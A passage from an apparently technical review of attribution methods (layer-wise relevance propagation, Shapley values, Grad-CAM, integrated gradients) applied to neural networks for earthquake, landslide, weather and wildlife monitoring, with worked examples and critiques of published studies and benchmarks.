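Here zᵢⱼ⁺ equals xᵢwᵢⱼ when that product is positive and zero otherwise, and zⱼ⁺ is the sum of the positive terms. In both versions of the example, the first unit now gets 2 and the second gets 0. The heatmaps are smoother, but they lose information about direction. Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2021), in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, point out that the fraction in this rule is never negative, so every input's attribution is either zero or has the same sign as the output. An input that lowered the score overall can still get a positive attribution if it raised some intermediate unit, because the rule ignores the routes through which it had the opposite effect.

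Users do not choose a baseline explicitly here either. Many networks use units that pass on positive totals unchanged and replace negative totals with zero. In those networks, the z rule gives exactly the same result as input times gradient, so it has the same hidden baseline of zero. Some analysts apply the z rule to the layers nearest the output and the positive-only rule to the convolutional layers below.

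### Shapley values

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised these values in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among its participants. To apply them to a seismogram, Abdullin and colleagues treated the east–west (E), north–south (N) and vertical (Z) components as the participants and the detector's score as the proceeds. The contribution of component i is:

φᵢ = Σ over S of [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)]

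In this formula, n is the number of components, S is any set of components (including the empty set) that excludes i, and |S| is the number of components in S. v(S) is the score when the detector receives only the components in S. The exclamation mark means a factorial, so 3! = 3 × 2 × 1.

The formula amounts to adding the components one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging the increase in score from adding i. Three components have six possible orders. E comes first in two of them, second after N in one, second after Z in one, and last in two. This gives the weights 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3.

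In this invented example, a detector scores 0.02 with no components kept; 0.40 with E alone, 0.44 with N alone and 0.50 with Z alone; 0.62 with E and N, 0.80 with E and Z, and 0.82 with N and Z; and 0.92 with all three. The table shows how much adding each component raises the score.

| Components already present | Weight | Increase from E | Increase from N | Increase from Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
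| None | 1/3 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| One horizontal component | 1/6 | 0.18 (joining N) | 0.22 (joining E) | 0.40 (joining E) |
| The remaining single component | 1/6 | 0.30 (joining Z) | 0.32 (joining Z) | 0.38 (joining N) |
| Both others | 1/3 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| **Weighted total** | | **0.24** | **0.27** | **0.39** |

For E, the calculation is 0.38/3 + 0.18/6 + 0.30/6 + 0.10/3 = 0.24. The three contributions add up to 0.90, which is the difference between the full score of 0.92 and the empty score of 0.02.

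A simpler approach would be to remove one component at a time from the full recording. That lowers the score by 0.10 for E, 0.12 for N and 0.30 for Z. These drops total only 0.52 of the 0.90 because the components contain overlapping evidence, so the other two partly make up for the one removed. Shapley values divide the credit for overlapping evidence among the components.

Other complete methods can divide the credit differently. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with values of 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero for both. Integrated gradients give all the credit to the input of 1, since it alone limits the output. Shapley values give each input half, because the output is zero when either input is at its baseline. They called the choice between these answers "somewhat subjective".

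### The cost of grouping samples

An analyst would usually prefer a Shapley value for every sample, to see which moments in the recording mattered. But each sample can be present or absent, so 9,003 samples have 2⁹⁰⁰³ combinations, a number with more than 2,700 digits, and no computer could evaluate them all. An analyst could instead estimate the values from random orders of the samples, but each order takes about 9,000 runs of the model. Explaining one 30-second window with a thousand orders would take about nine million runs and still give only approximate values.

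Abdullin and colleagues grouped the samples by component because three components give only eight combinations. This grouping removes all information about timing. In the invented example, the vertical component's 0.39 might come from the start of the P wave, a passing lorry or a steady hum peculiar to the station. One part of the component might also have raised the score while another lowered it, in which case 0.39 is only the net effect.

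Abdullin and colleagues scored each combination by the highest probability anywhere in the window, and that peak can move when a component is removed. The eight scores may therefore refer to different moments, so the contributions do not necessarily explain any single pick.

An intermediate grouping could divide each component into six five-second blocks, giving 18 groups and 262,144 combinations. This is feasible for a few important recordings. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for exact calculation at around 20 groups.

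### What replaces a missing component

Abdullin and colleagues removed a component by replacing it with zeros. A working seismometer never records a perfectly flat line, because the ground moves slightly in every direction even between earthquakes. Strong shaking on two components and a flat line on the third would normally mean that the equipment had failed. Seven of the eight inputs in the Shapley calculation contain at least one flat component. Unless the developers trained the network on recordings with missing components, it has had no chance to learn a sensible response to them. The network's score might drop because useful evidence is gone or simply because the input is strange, and the Shapley value does not distinguish between these causes.

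Replacing the component with real noise from the same station removes the flat line, but the combination is still unrealistic because an earthquake that shakes the ground strongly in two directions rarely leaves the third undisturbed. A more elaborate option is to replace the component with motion that plausibly accompanies the remaining ones. The contribution of Z then reflects what it adds beyond the information already in E and N. Generating this motion requires a second model, which also needs to be checked.

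Sarpong and Commey report that specialists disagree about which approach is right. Some favour replacing inputs independently because they want to know what the model itself responds to. Others object that this tests the model on data it will never receive. A seismic network checking a picker before deployment has reason to consider both concerns, so it could calculate the values each way and investigate any large difference.

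### An analyst's routine before deployment

The analyst should choose the cases before seeing any heatmaps, to avoid favouring cases whose heatmaps look convincing. A useful set would include correct detections, misses, false alarms and quiet periods, and would cover every station and earthquakes of different sizes and distances. The analyst should then write down which parts of the input a good model ought to use in each case, still before seeing the heatmaps. For a P-wave pick, that might be the vertical component around the arrival, and very little before it.

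Next comes the choice of method, which depends on what the analyst wants to know.

| Question | Method | Choices to record |
|---|---|---|
| Would a small change at this moment alter the score? | Gradient | Raw score or probability |
| How much did each sample contribute, relative to zero? | Input times gradient | Units and rescaling |
| How much did each sample contribute, relative to a chosen reference? | Integrated gradients | Baseline, number of points |
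| Which part of the recording supported this answer? | Grad-CAM | Layer |
| How does the score divide when traced back through the network? | Layer-wise relevance propagation | Rule used in each layer |
| How much did each component contribute? | Shapley values | Grouping, replacement for missing data |

Mamalakis and colleagues recommend using several methods and explaining the answers the model rejected as well as the one it chose. Disagreement between methods needs careful interpretation, since a gradient and a Shapley value should often differ. Sarpong and Commey advise first checking that the methods being compared explain the same output and use comparable baselines. They also want analysts to report at least one basic check of the method, such as whether the heatmap changes when random numbers replace the network's learned weights.

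Looking at many recordings together helps in comparing explanations with physics. In *Combining Deep Learning with Physics Based Features in Explosion-Earthquake Discrimination*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2022) studied a model that distinguishes earthquakes from underground explosions, averaging Grad-CAM values over recordings grouped into 20-kilometre distance bands. For earthquakes, the model relied mostly on the P and S waves and the interval between them. For nearby explosions, it relied more on the P wave, which makes sense because explosions generate weak S waves.

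A less expected pattern appeared in a version of the model that used the frequencies in each recording, where the most important frequencies fell with distance for earthquakes but not for explosions. Kong and colleagues suspected that this came from the mix of earthquakes in the data, since small earthquakes produce higher frequencies and were recorded mostly at nearby stations. They found that the earthquakes recorded at greater distances were larger, while explosions were about the same size at all distances. This supports their explanation but also suggests that the model could be using size as a shortcut to help tell earthquakes from explosions. An analyst could test that by comparing earthquakes and explosions of equal magnitude.

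Kong and colleagues also tested the model on regions left out of training. It separated explosions from earthquakes almost perfectly when the training and test recordings came from the same regions, but did much worse in a new region. The heatmaps broadly matched seismologists' experience, so an analyst who checked only the heatmaps could have missed this weakness.

When an explanation does not match expectations, the fault may lie in the model, the explanation or the expectation. The analyst can start by recalculating the explanation with a different baseline or more points, since a feature that disappears probably came from the method. If the feature remains, the analyst can replace the highlighted part of the recording with noise from the same station and run the model again. A large drop in the score suggests that the model uses that part, although the edited recording is somewhat artificial.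 The analyst then needs new data, such as recordings from stations where the feature is absent, to determine whether it is a shortcut or real physics that the analyst had overlooked. The analyst should also run these tests on a few explanations that looked right, since a plausible explanation can still be wrong.

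## Explanation studies of real monitoring models

Researchers have applied explanation methods to models that monitor earthquakes, landslides, volcanoes, storms and wildlife. In most of these studies, the explanations agreed with what the researchers expected a sound model to use. In several, they helped account for errors the researchers had already found. The explanations seldom led anyone to change a model, and none of the studies below reports that an explanation changed a decision to deploy a model.

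### PhaseNet and small earthquakes in British Columbia

Abdullin and colleagues released the most detailed of the seismic studies in October 2025 and revised it in 2026. They used about 10,000 half-minute recordings from nine sensors in British Columbia. Half of the recordings contained an earthquake of roughly magnitude 0.5 to 2.5. They used PhaseNet without retraining it, with 100 recordings to set the thresholds for accepting a detection and 9,000 to test the results.

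The team judged the Grad-CAM heatmaps by eye. For a clear earthquake, the heatmap peaked sharply around the P arrival and more weakly at the S arrival. For a faint earthquake the peaks were broader, and for noise the heatmap was weak and scattered. The team made heatmaps for many recordings but showed three, and did not measure how often the highlighted parts overlapped the arrivals. In the 2025 version, they wrote that they had "visually verified" that PhaseNet's decisions were geophysically valid, but in the revision they wrote more cautiously that the strongest activations generally align with the arrivals. They proposed measuring the overlap in future work.

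Even a large overlap might reveal little about why PhaseNet made a pick, because training already makes its output peak at each arrival. Abdullin and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to the last convolutional layer, which is close to that output. If the layer feeds directly into the probabilities, the heatmap will largely reproduce them. It would then show where PhaseNet put the pick, which the output already shows, but not which features of the ground motion led to it.

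### Does the vertical component drive P-wave detections?

The Shapley values are easier to check because Abdullin and colleagues published averages for each component. They conclude that PhaseNet "primarily uses vertical ground motion to find P-wave arrivals" and relies on the horizontal components for S waves, as seismologists would expect. The table shows each component's average contribution in earthquake recordings, ignoring sign, and how often it contributed most.

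| Component | P: average | P: largest, earthquakes | P: largest, noise | S: average | S: largest, earthquakes | S: largest, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| East–west | 0.31 | 15.1% | 24.3% | 0.36 | 50.5% | 24.2% |
| North–south | 0.33 | 35.2% | 24.4% | 0.33 | 45.6% | 23.0% |
| Vertical | 0.30 | 49.7% | 51.4% | 0.19 | 3.9% | 52.8% |

These figures do not support the claim about P waves. The vertical component has the lowest average of the three, although the differences are small. The team emphasises that it makes the largest contribution in about half of the earthquake recordings, but it does so just as often in noise, which contains no P waves. PhaseNet may respond slightly more to vertical motion whatever the cause.

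The claim about S waves is much better supported. The vertical component makes the largest contribution to the S score in 52.8 per cent of noise recordings but in only 3.9 per cent of earthquake recordings. Its average contribution in earthquakes is also well below those of the horizontal components. The pattern changes when an S wave is present, as it should if PhaseNet uses the direction of shaking to recognise S waves.

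The team also tested the detector with components removed. Its F1 was 0.972 without the vertical component and 0.964 with all three. PhaseNet may still use vertical motion to time P waves, because the detector accepts a recording if either the P score or the S score is high enough, and the horizontal components may supply the evidence. But the test gives no reason to repair a broken vertical channel before a horizontal one, as an operator might do after reading that vertical motion drives P detections.

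### Using Shapley values to accept or reject detections

Abdullin and colleagues then built the explanations into the detector. For each recording, they calculated six Shapley values, which measure how much each of the three components contributed to the P score and the S score. They averaged the absolute values of these six numbers and accepted the recording as an earthquake if the average was at least 0.18. The ordinary rule accepted a recording if its highest P or S probability exceeded 0.87.

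On the 9,000 test recordings, the new rule reduced missed earthquakes from 186 to 140 and increased false alarms from 45 to 50. The published F1 rose from 0.97 to 0.98, but F1 calculated from the counts rose less, from 0.974 to 0.979. The counts also put the ordinary rule's false alarm rate at 1 per cent of noise recordings, while its rounded F1 and recall alone would suggest roughly 2 per cent. In continuous data, the new rule would add about three false alarms per station per day.

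Lowering the probability threshold would also have reduced misses and added false alarms. The team chose both thresholds using 50 earthquakes and 50 noise recordings, so a few cases could have shifted either one. Part of the improvement may therefore come from where the thresholds happened to fall.

It is also doubtful that the explanations themselves contributed anything. Because Shapley values add up to the full score minus the empty score, the average of the six, if all are positive, is:

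average = [(P − P₀) + (S − S₀)] / 6

Here P and S are the highest P and S probabilities in the recording, and P₀ and S₀ are the corresponding probabilities for a flat line. The result does not depend on how credit is divided among the components. If PhaseNet assigns probabilities near zero to a flat line, an average of at least 0.18 requires P + S to be at least 1.08.

A faint earthquake with a P probability of 0.80 and an S probability of 0.60 would fail the ordinary rule because neither exceeds 0.87, but it would pass the new one because they add up to 1.40. A burst of noise with probabilities of 0.90 and 0.05 would pass the ordinary rule and fail the new one. Adding the P and S probabilities that PhaseNet already provides would lead to the same decisions. Negative Shapley values would make this sum differ from the Shapley-based calculation, but Abdullin and colleagues report that negative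 contributions were typically small. They did not test the simpler rule, so their results do not show that the explanations improved detection.

The team also describes a version that accepts a recording if it passes either threshold. This version can recover missed earthquakes but cannot remove false alarms that the ordinary rule lets through.

The Shapley rule had a larger advantage over the ordinary rule when the team added artificial noise, resetting the thresholds at each noise level. With harmonic noise twice as strong as the original signal, F1 was about 0.75 for the Shapley rule and 0.66 for the ordinary rule. Half of the test recordings contained earthquakes, so a detector that accepted everything would have scored 0.67. The ordinary rule did no better than that, and the Shapley rule did only moderately better. The Shapley rule handled random noise well, keeping F1 near 0.95 until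 the noise was about 1.8 times as strong as the signal, while the ordinary rule fell to about 0.79 at twice the signal. Adding the P and S probabilities might help in the same way, since noise is less likely to imitate both waves than one.

The rule filters individual recordings while PhaseNet is in service, so it does not show whether PhaseNet is ready for deployment. PhaseNet with the filter is in effect a new detector, and an operator would have to test it like any other. Abdullin and colleagues acknowledge that the rule's thresholds may need resetting when the noise or the size of the earthquakes changes.

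### Explanations that matched expectations

A heatmap that highlights an earthquake is stronger evidence if the model was trained without being given the earthquake's position. *Interpreting convolutional neural network decision for earthquake detection with feature map visualization* (Majstorović and colleagues, 2023) examines a network that labels 25 seconds of ground motion as either earthquake or noise. The network was trained on 65,000 earthquake recordings and 65,000 noise recordings (Majstorović, Giffard-Roisin and Poli, 2021, *Tackling earthquake detection problem using 1D Convolutional Neural Networks*). The labels did not include the earthquake's position in the window. The network reached 97 per cent accuracy, and layer-wise relevance propagation showed that it had learned to find that position.

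But the network recognised earthquakes differently from an analyst. *Interpreting convolutional neural network decision for earthquake detection with backward optimisation* (2021) reports that relevance was highest where the signal had the most energy, in the S wave and then the P wave. Relevance was low in the interval before the P wave and in the coda, the fading vibration after the main waves. An analyst normally looks for the P onset first, and STA/LTA needs the quiet interval before it.

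The researchers also used backward optimisation. They kept the trained weights fixed and repeatedly adjusted a blank, random or real recording until the network's output was as close as possible to "earthquake". They could then compare the result with real ground motion.

Relying on the S wave may be fine for building a catalogue, but it would be a serious problem for early warning, because the useful seconds come before the S wave arrives. A developer could test for this reliance by replacing everything from the S arrival onwards with noise and checking whether the network still detects the earthquake, which would be useful to know even if the heatmap turned out to be wrong.

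There are two reasons to be careful with these heatmaps. The 2021 slides show a version of relevance propagation that keeps only positive relevance, so the quiet interval before the P wave could have counted against a detection and still looked irrelevant. Majstorović and colleagues also point out that retraining with the same data and settings produces different weights, so an operator should check the explanations again for the trained copy that will go into service. Their later abstract, *Post hoc visual interpretation of convolutional neural network model for earthquake detection* (Majstorovic, Giffard-Roisin and Poli, 2022), reports that the network coped well with earthquakes of different sizes and distances, although the training labels included neither size nor distance.

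Weather researchers have found similarly plausible patterns. Radke, Fuchs and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining neural networks for detection of tropical cyclones and atmospheric rivers*, studied networks that outline storms on global maps from a climate simulation. The relevant inputs for atmospheric rivers, which are long, narrow bands of moist air, were elongated bands of moisture and eastward winds. For cyclones, they were small peaks in moisture and circular winds.

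Air pressure had little relevance, which is surprising because conventional programs often find cyclones by searching for low pressure. The wind and moisture maps may have made the pressure map unnecessary. Retraining the network without pressure and comparing the scores would test this.

Relevance propagation could not show whether the networks use the shapes of weather systems, as Radke and colleagues suspect they do. A heatmap can highlight every point in a moist band without showing that the band's length mattered. The method also gives no relevance to inputs of zero, and the usual rescaling makes each variable's average value zero. A network could therefore rely on a fairly average temperature or wind speed without the heatmap showing it.

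The network's outlines were inaccurate even though its heatmaps were plausible. Even on the training data, the overlap between the network's outlines and the experts' was 43.6 per cent of their combined area for atmospheric rivers and 37.7 per cent for cyclones. Some of this disagreement came from the labels, because experts sometimes outlined the same weather very differently.

In *Tremor Waveform Denoising and Automatic Location with Neural Network Interpretation*, Hulbert, Jolivet and colleagues (2020) found a better way to check an explanation than judging it by eye. They studied tremor, a weak, prolonged shaking that often accompanies slow slip on a fault and lacks clear P and S arrivals. They trained a network on spectrograms of about 165,000 examples of tremor and 250,000 of noise from the west coast of North America. Spectrograms show how the strength of each frequency changes over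 time.

Working on each station separately, the researchers used integrated gradients to find the parts of each spectrogram that supported a detection, discarded the rest, and converted what remained back into ground motion. The resulting pulses crossed the network of stations at about the speed expected of S waves. The detector processed one station at a time and had no information about this speed, so the match is good evidence that the highlighted parts contained real tremor. It does not rule out that the detector also used other parts of the signal.

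The team then used these pulses to locate tremor near Vancouver Island. They found about 67,000 tremors in three months, compared with 11,000 in the regional catalogue, partly because their method counted shorter signals separately. As a check on the heatmaps, they accepted a location only if the signals from at least five pairs of stations were strongly correlated.

### Explanations of known errors

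When a model has already made a mistake, researchers can use an explanation to investigate that specific error. In *Explainable AI for Transparent Seismic Signal Classification* (2024), Jiang, Stankovic and colleagues investigated errors in a network that monitors Super-Sauze, a slow-moving landslide in the French Alps. The network sorts 15-second recordings into earthquakes, rockfalls, noise and "quakes", which are small shocks probably caused by cracking within the landslide.

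In recordings that the network classified correctly, relevance propagation highlighted features that geoscientists associate with each class. For quakes, it highlighted a single peak, mostly below 20 hertz, and for rockfalls, several peaks at higher frequencies. For earthquakes, it highlighted the P wave followed by a strong, low-frequency S wave. When the network mistook a quake for a rockfall, relevance propagation highlighted several peaks. The team concluded that a burst of noise just after the quake had caused the error because it resembled a rockfall. Removing the burst and running the network again would have tested that conclusion.

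*A human-on-the-loop approach for labelling seismic recordings from landslide site* (Jiang, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examines an earthquake that the network had classified as noise. The earthquake's frequencies were below 3 hertz, but the software filtered out everything below 5 hertz before the recording reached the network. The relevance map showed no meaningful pattern because only background noise was left. This discovery was useful because retraining the network could not have recovered the signal. Comparing the recording before and after filtering would have revealed the same fault.

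The landslide network also shows that an observatory can learn little about a model's overall performance from heatmaps of a few correct examples. The network's explanations for correctly classified quakes looked convincing, but of the 123 recordings it labelled as quakes in the final results, 95 were noise and two were rockfalls, so about four in five quake detections were false.

Heatmaps may be easier to use on maps and photographs than on seismograms, because people can look at the highlighted place and see what is there. A highlighted moment in a seismogram might be a lorry, a rockfall or something else. In *Explainability Analysis of CNN in Detection of Volcanic Deformation Signal*, Beker, Ansari and colleagues (2022) trained a network on artificial maps of ground movement to detect slow deformation at volcanoes. Using Grad-CAM, they traced its mistakes on some maps to salt lakes, which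 an analyst can identify from their location, and to signals associated with slopes.

A developer could act on this explanation by adding salt lakes and slope effects to the artificial training maps, or by sending detections in such places to an analyst. But Grad-CAM could not show the smallest deformation the network could detect. Beker and colleagues tested this by varying the strength of the deformation, and found a limit of about one centimetre of total movement over five years. Thorossian recommends pairing explanations with this kind of test in seismology, by adding artificial events of known strength and frequency to recordings.

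A recent wildlife-monitoring study includes more measurements. In *On Thin Ice*, Zhou, Aghakishiyeva and colleagues (2025) trained a network to draw boxes around harbour seals in 1,974 drone photographs from Glacier Bay National Park in Alaska. They applied three explanation methods, LayerCAM, HiResCAM and LIME, to 76 test images containing 132 labelled boxes. LayerCAM and HiResCAM are more detailed variants of Grad-CAM, while LIME changes parts of an image and fits a simple model to the effects on the network's output.

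The three methods gave different results for what the same network was using. The highest value fell inside the labelled box 95 per cent of the time with LayerCAM, 92 per cent with LIME and only 70 per cent with HiResCAM. A team that used only HiResCAM might have worried that the network was using the surrounding ice, but would probably have been satisfied if it had used LayerCAM instead.

To get more direct evidence, Zhou and colleagues altered the seals and ran the network again. Covering a seal removed the detection 97 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for replacing it with random noise and only 21 per cent for blurring it. They concluded that the network relied mainly on the outline and overall form of the body, not on the surroundings. The results show that the network needs something like a seal in the image, but it might also need ice around the seal. Putting the same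 seals on different backgrounds would help to settle this.

The network mistook several patches of black ice for seals. In the example the team published, the network was 58 per cent confident, and LayerCAM, HiResCAM and LIME all highlighted the ice. Anyone looking at the photograph could have seen the mistake from the box the network had drawn around the ice, but the heatmaps helped to rule out some other cause nearby. The team proposed adding more pictures of black ice without seals to the training data but did not report doing so.

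Several of the same researchers later argued in *Explainable AI for Biodiversity Monitoring and Ecological Image Analysis* (Bent, Houliston and colleagues, 2026) that explanations should become a standard part of validating ecological models. They add a second case, in which a network outlines the body parts of whales and dolphins, and report that explanations can uncover problems at image edges and where an animal is partly hidden. They warn against relying on visual inspection alone and suggest, among other things, measuring how often a model's attributions fall on the animal across a whole test set and comparing the results between habitats and seasons.

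Bent and colleagues also describe a 2019 study by Sara Beery and colleagues, who found that networks trained on camera-trap photographs became much less accurate in new regions, often because they had learned to associate animals with particular backgrounds. Explanations could help developers identify the backgrounds responsible, but exposing the weakness first required photographs from new locations.

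### What the researchers changed

The landslide study went further than most by using explanations to correct its data. Jiang and colleagues tested their network on three days of recordings that an expert had labelled. Whenever the network disagreed with a label, they asked the same expert to recheck it with the relevance map. The expert changed nine labels: seven from quake to noise, one from earthquake to noise, and one from quake to rockfall. The team also removed 38 noise recordings that might have caused confusion because they were made within 30 seconds of other events.

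The proportion of quakes that the network detected then rose from 56.5 to 68.4 per cent, although the network had not improved. It correctly identified the same 26 quakes before and after, but the number of labelled quakes had fallen from 46 to 38. The results for noise improved for a similar reason. A comparison of the tables from before and after the changes shows that the network had misclassified all 38 noise recordings that the team removed.

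Some of the new labels may well be right, because small landslide signals are hard to identify and a second look can catch mistakes. But the expert reviewed only cases where the network's answer differed from the original label, so the review could correct errors that had counted against the network but not those that had counted in its favour. The expert also saw the explanation for the network's answer while reconsidering, which could have made that answer more persuasive.

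A fairer review would include recordings on which the network and the expert had agreed. A second expert could label them without knowing the network's answer, and the team could show the relevance maps for only half of them to test whether the maps helped. The 2024 conference paper reports the corrected counts as the network's results without describing the relabelling, so readers would not know that the original labels gave lower scores.

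Kong and colleagues improved a model, but not because of heatmaps. They had recordings of 90 underground explosions and nearly 300 earthquakes from four areas of the United States. For the test in familiar regions, they split the recordings at random, so recordings of the same explosion could appear in both the training and the test data. The network may therefore have been able to recognise particular events or places. Kong and colleagues mention the risk that a network will learn an event's location or timing instead of the properties that make it an explosion.

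The researchers combined the network with a measurement seismologists already used, the ratio of P-wave to S-wave strength. This made almost no difference in familiar regions. In new regions, where the original network did much worse, the combined model performed better than either the network or the ratio alone. The idea for the change came from seismology rather than from the heatmaps, although the heatmaps helped the researchers understand the network.

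The table sorts the studies by what the explanations did. The last column includes proposals and changes that the explanations did not cause.

| Study | Matched expectations? | Explained a known error? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdullin and colleagues, small earthquakes | Yes for S waves, not clearly for P waves | No | A new rule for accepting detections |
| Majstorović and colleagues, earthquake detection | Partly | No | Suggestions for designing better models |
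| Radke and colleagues, storms | Mostly | No | Suggestions for better explanation methods |
| Hulbert and colleagues, tremor | Yes, with a physical check | No | A new way to locate tremor |
| Kong and colleagues, explosions | Mostly | No | A better model, for other reasons |
| Jiang and colleagues, landslides | Yes | Yes | Nine changed labels and a proposal to retrain |
| Beker and colleagues, volcanoes | Not the main aim | Yes | Specific faults to correct |
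| Zhou and colleagues, seals | Mostly | Yes | A proposal to add training images |

Engineering has at least one clearer example of an explanation improving a model. Abdullin and colleagues describe 2025 work by Wang and others on detecting structural damage, which used Shapley values to choose the most useful inputs. A new model built from those inputs was significantly more accurate than the original. Here the explanation helped improve a model during development, which is different from discovering that a finished model is unsafe to use.

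The published studies may undercount such discoveries. A developer who sees a suspicious heatmap can fix the model and publish only the better version, and an observatory that rejects a model may have little reason to write a paper about it. Institutions could find out how often this happens by recording every explanation check. Each record would need to include what the reviewer had concluded from the test scores before seeing the explanation, so that later readers could tell whether the explanation changed the decision.

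## Tests of explanation methods where the right answer is known

In the case studies, nobody knew for certain what the models had learned, so researchers could only compare a heatmap with their expectations or rerun the model with altered input. An attribution benchmark avoids this problem. Researchers choose a mathematical function whose output they can divide exactly among its inputs, generate data from it, and train a network until it reproduces the function almost perfectly. They then apply explanation methods to the network and compare the results with each input's true contribution.

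### A known link between sea temperatures and weather

Mamalakis and colleagues based a benchmark on a common climate problem, predicting conditions in one region from sea-surface temperatures around the world. They generated a million artificial maps, each giving the departure from normal temperature at 458 grid points, with the same correlations between places as in real observations. The quantity to predict was a sum of separate effects, one for each point:

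F(x) = C₁(x₁) + C₂(x₂) + … + C₄₅₈(x₄₅₈)

Each Cᵢ was a continuous, piecewise linear function with several bends, equal to zero at the normal temperature. Because each term in the formula depends on only one grid point, point i contributes exactly Cᵢ(xᵢ) relative to a baseline map of normal temperatures.

The team trained a network on 900,000 of the maps. Its R² on the other 100,000 was slightly above 0.99, so its predictions accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation in the output. Four methods did well: input times gradient, integrated gradients, the z rule of layer-wise relevance propagation, and occlusion, which sets one input at a time to zero and records the change in output. Their heatmaps had an average correlation of about 0.8 with the true contributions. The correlation was close to zero for plain gradients. They aren't wrong, because they measure sensitivity, but a scientist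 who read them as contributions would have learned almost nothing about how much each input contributed to a prediction.

The positive-only rule of relevance propagation got signs wrong. In one example the Atlantic lowered the output, but the heatmap showed the whole ocean raising it. Across the test maps, the rule regularly failed to distinguish evidence for the prediction from evidence against it. This did not happen with a linear model, so testing the rule only on a simple model would have missed the fault.

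The score of 0.8 for the four successful methods reflects how closely the network matched F, as well as the accuracy of the methods. Occlusion and integrated gradients are exact for this kind of function. Setting xᵢ to zero lowers F by Cᵢ(xᵢ), and adding up the slope of Cᵢ between zero and xᵢ gives the same amount. Both methods would have scored almost exactly 1 if the network had been identical to F, so most of the shortfall must come from the network, which had learned a somewhat different function despite its excellent predictions.

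The team's comparison with linear regression supports this. For a linear model, input times gradient gives each input's exact contribution relative to zero, but its average correlation with the truth here was only about 0.55. The explanation described the model correctly, but the model approximated F poorly, with an R² of 0.65.

Correlated inputs make such differences likely. Suppose two neighbouring points always have nearly the same temperature and the true output is their sum. A network that doubles one temperature and ignores the other will predict almost as well as one that adds them, and a faithful explanation of it will attribute the whole output to that one point. Krell, Mamalakis and colleagues trained sets of networks on data with increasingly strong correlations in *The influence of correlated features on neural network attribution methods in geoscience*. The explanations varied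 more as the correlations grew, apparently because the networks had learned different patterns for the same task.

Krell and colleagues suggest comparing explanations from several trained networks, since wide variation is a warning sign. They also found that grouping neighbouring points brought the explanations closer to the truth. However, *Aggregation strategies to improve XAI for geoscience models* reports that explanations of FogNet, a network that forecasts coastal fog, depended heavily on how the researchers grouped the inputs, and that relying on a single grouping was misleading.

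### Circles against squares

For another benchmark, Mamalakis and colleagues used a convolutional network, the same type as PhaseNet. Each picture measured 65 by 65 pixels and contained circular and square frames of various sizes. The network had to decide which shape covered more pixels, and it was right for slightly over 99 per cent of 50,000 test pictures. The researchers assumed that, compared with a blank picture, every pixel in a frame contributed the same amount, positive for the shape under study and negative for the other.

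The table gives each method's correlation with this assumed truth for two example pictures. Deep SHAP is a fast approximation of Shapley values that works backwards through the network. The composite rule combines the z rule with the positive-only rule. Its coarse version also spreads relevance evenly in the lowest layers.

| Method | Correlation with assumed truth | Heatmap after subtracting 1 from every pixel |
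|---|---|---|
| Composite relevance propagation | 0.8–0.9 | Very different |
| Composite rule, coarse version | about 0.7 | Similar |
| Input times gradient, z rule | 0.5–0.6 | Very different |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.5–0.6 | Very different |
| Deep SHAP | 0.5–0.6 | Similar |
| Positive-only rule | 0.1–0.2 | Very different |

The composite rule also had the highest correlations across many other pictures, and the positive-only rule had the lowest. An analyst with a single heatmap and no known answer could not have told whether its correlation was high or low.

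Some of the heatmaps were noisy because of gradient shattering, in which the gradient of a deep network varies almost at random from one input to the next. Many networks contain units that switch on or off at zero, which divides the inputs into regions with different slopes. Adding layers usually creates more and smaller regions. The gradient at each point is still correct, but it can vary too erratically between points to interpret.

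The problem was worse in a network almost twice as deep, which counted atmospheric rivers on maps of simulated weather. Gradients, input times gradient, integrated gradients and the z rule all produced heatmaps too noisy to read. The composite rule and Deep SHAP highlighted winds near the atmospheric rivers that experts had marked. But this test had no known right answer for the heatmaps, and the network chose correctly between "none", "one" and "two or more" only 62 per cent of the time. The clearer heatmaps are easier to use but not necessarily more faithful to the network.

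The right-hand column shows that most methods had the same weakness as input times gradient. Their heatmaps changed when the inputs were shifted, although the predictions did not. After the shift, pixels inside the frames had a value of zero, and several methods, even the composite rule, assigned them no relevance although the network was still comparing the frames. The team got very similar results after training a new network on the shifted pictures.

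Mamalakis and colleagues call this the "ignorant to zero input" issue. It could matter for a landslide model, because a rain gauge that reads zero is good evidence that no rain is loading the slope. A method with a zero baseline would not attribute any of a low predicted risk to that reading. For the shifted pictures, integrated gradients with a baseline of −1 would have restored the original heatmap exactly, because the input and the baseline would have shifted by the same amount. Input times gradient has no adjustable baseline, so its users would have to rescale the data.

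The scores in this benchmark also depend on the assumption that every pixel in a frame matters equally. A network might correctly estimate the area of a square from the positions of its corners. An explanation that highlighted only the corners would then be faithful but get a low score. The sea-temperature benchmark is less vulnerable to this problem because the formula fixes the contribution of each point.

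### One prediction, four baselines

In *Carefully choose the baseline*, Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022) tested how much the choice of baseline matters on a more realistic task. They trained a network to estimate the global average temperature from a map of one year's temperatures in a climate simulation. The correct answer was the global average temperature averaged over 80 simulations, which removes most natural variation and leaves the effect of greenhouse gases and other outside influences. The network's average error on test simulations was about 0.07 °C.

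For one simulated map of 2022, the network estimated 15.4 °C. The team explained this estimate with integrated gradients four times, changing only the baseline.

| Baseline | Network's estimate for the baseline | Difference to explain | Where attributions were largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 °C everywhere | about 0 °C | +15.4 °C | Between 55°S and 55°N, and parts of Antarctica |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1 °C | +1.3 °C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, North Pacific |
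| 2025 | 15.7 °C | −0.3 °C | North Pacific, Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18.0 °C | −2.6 °C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, North Pacific |

The Himalayas were important for distinguishing 2022 from the nineteenth century but not for distinguishing it from a planet at 0 °C. A scientist who used only the zero baseline could easily have concluded that the network made little use of the Himalayas. The zero baseline was also unrealistic, because the network had never received a map with zero everywhere.

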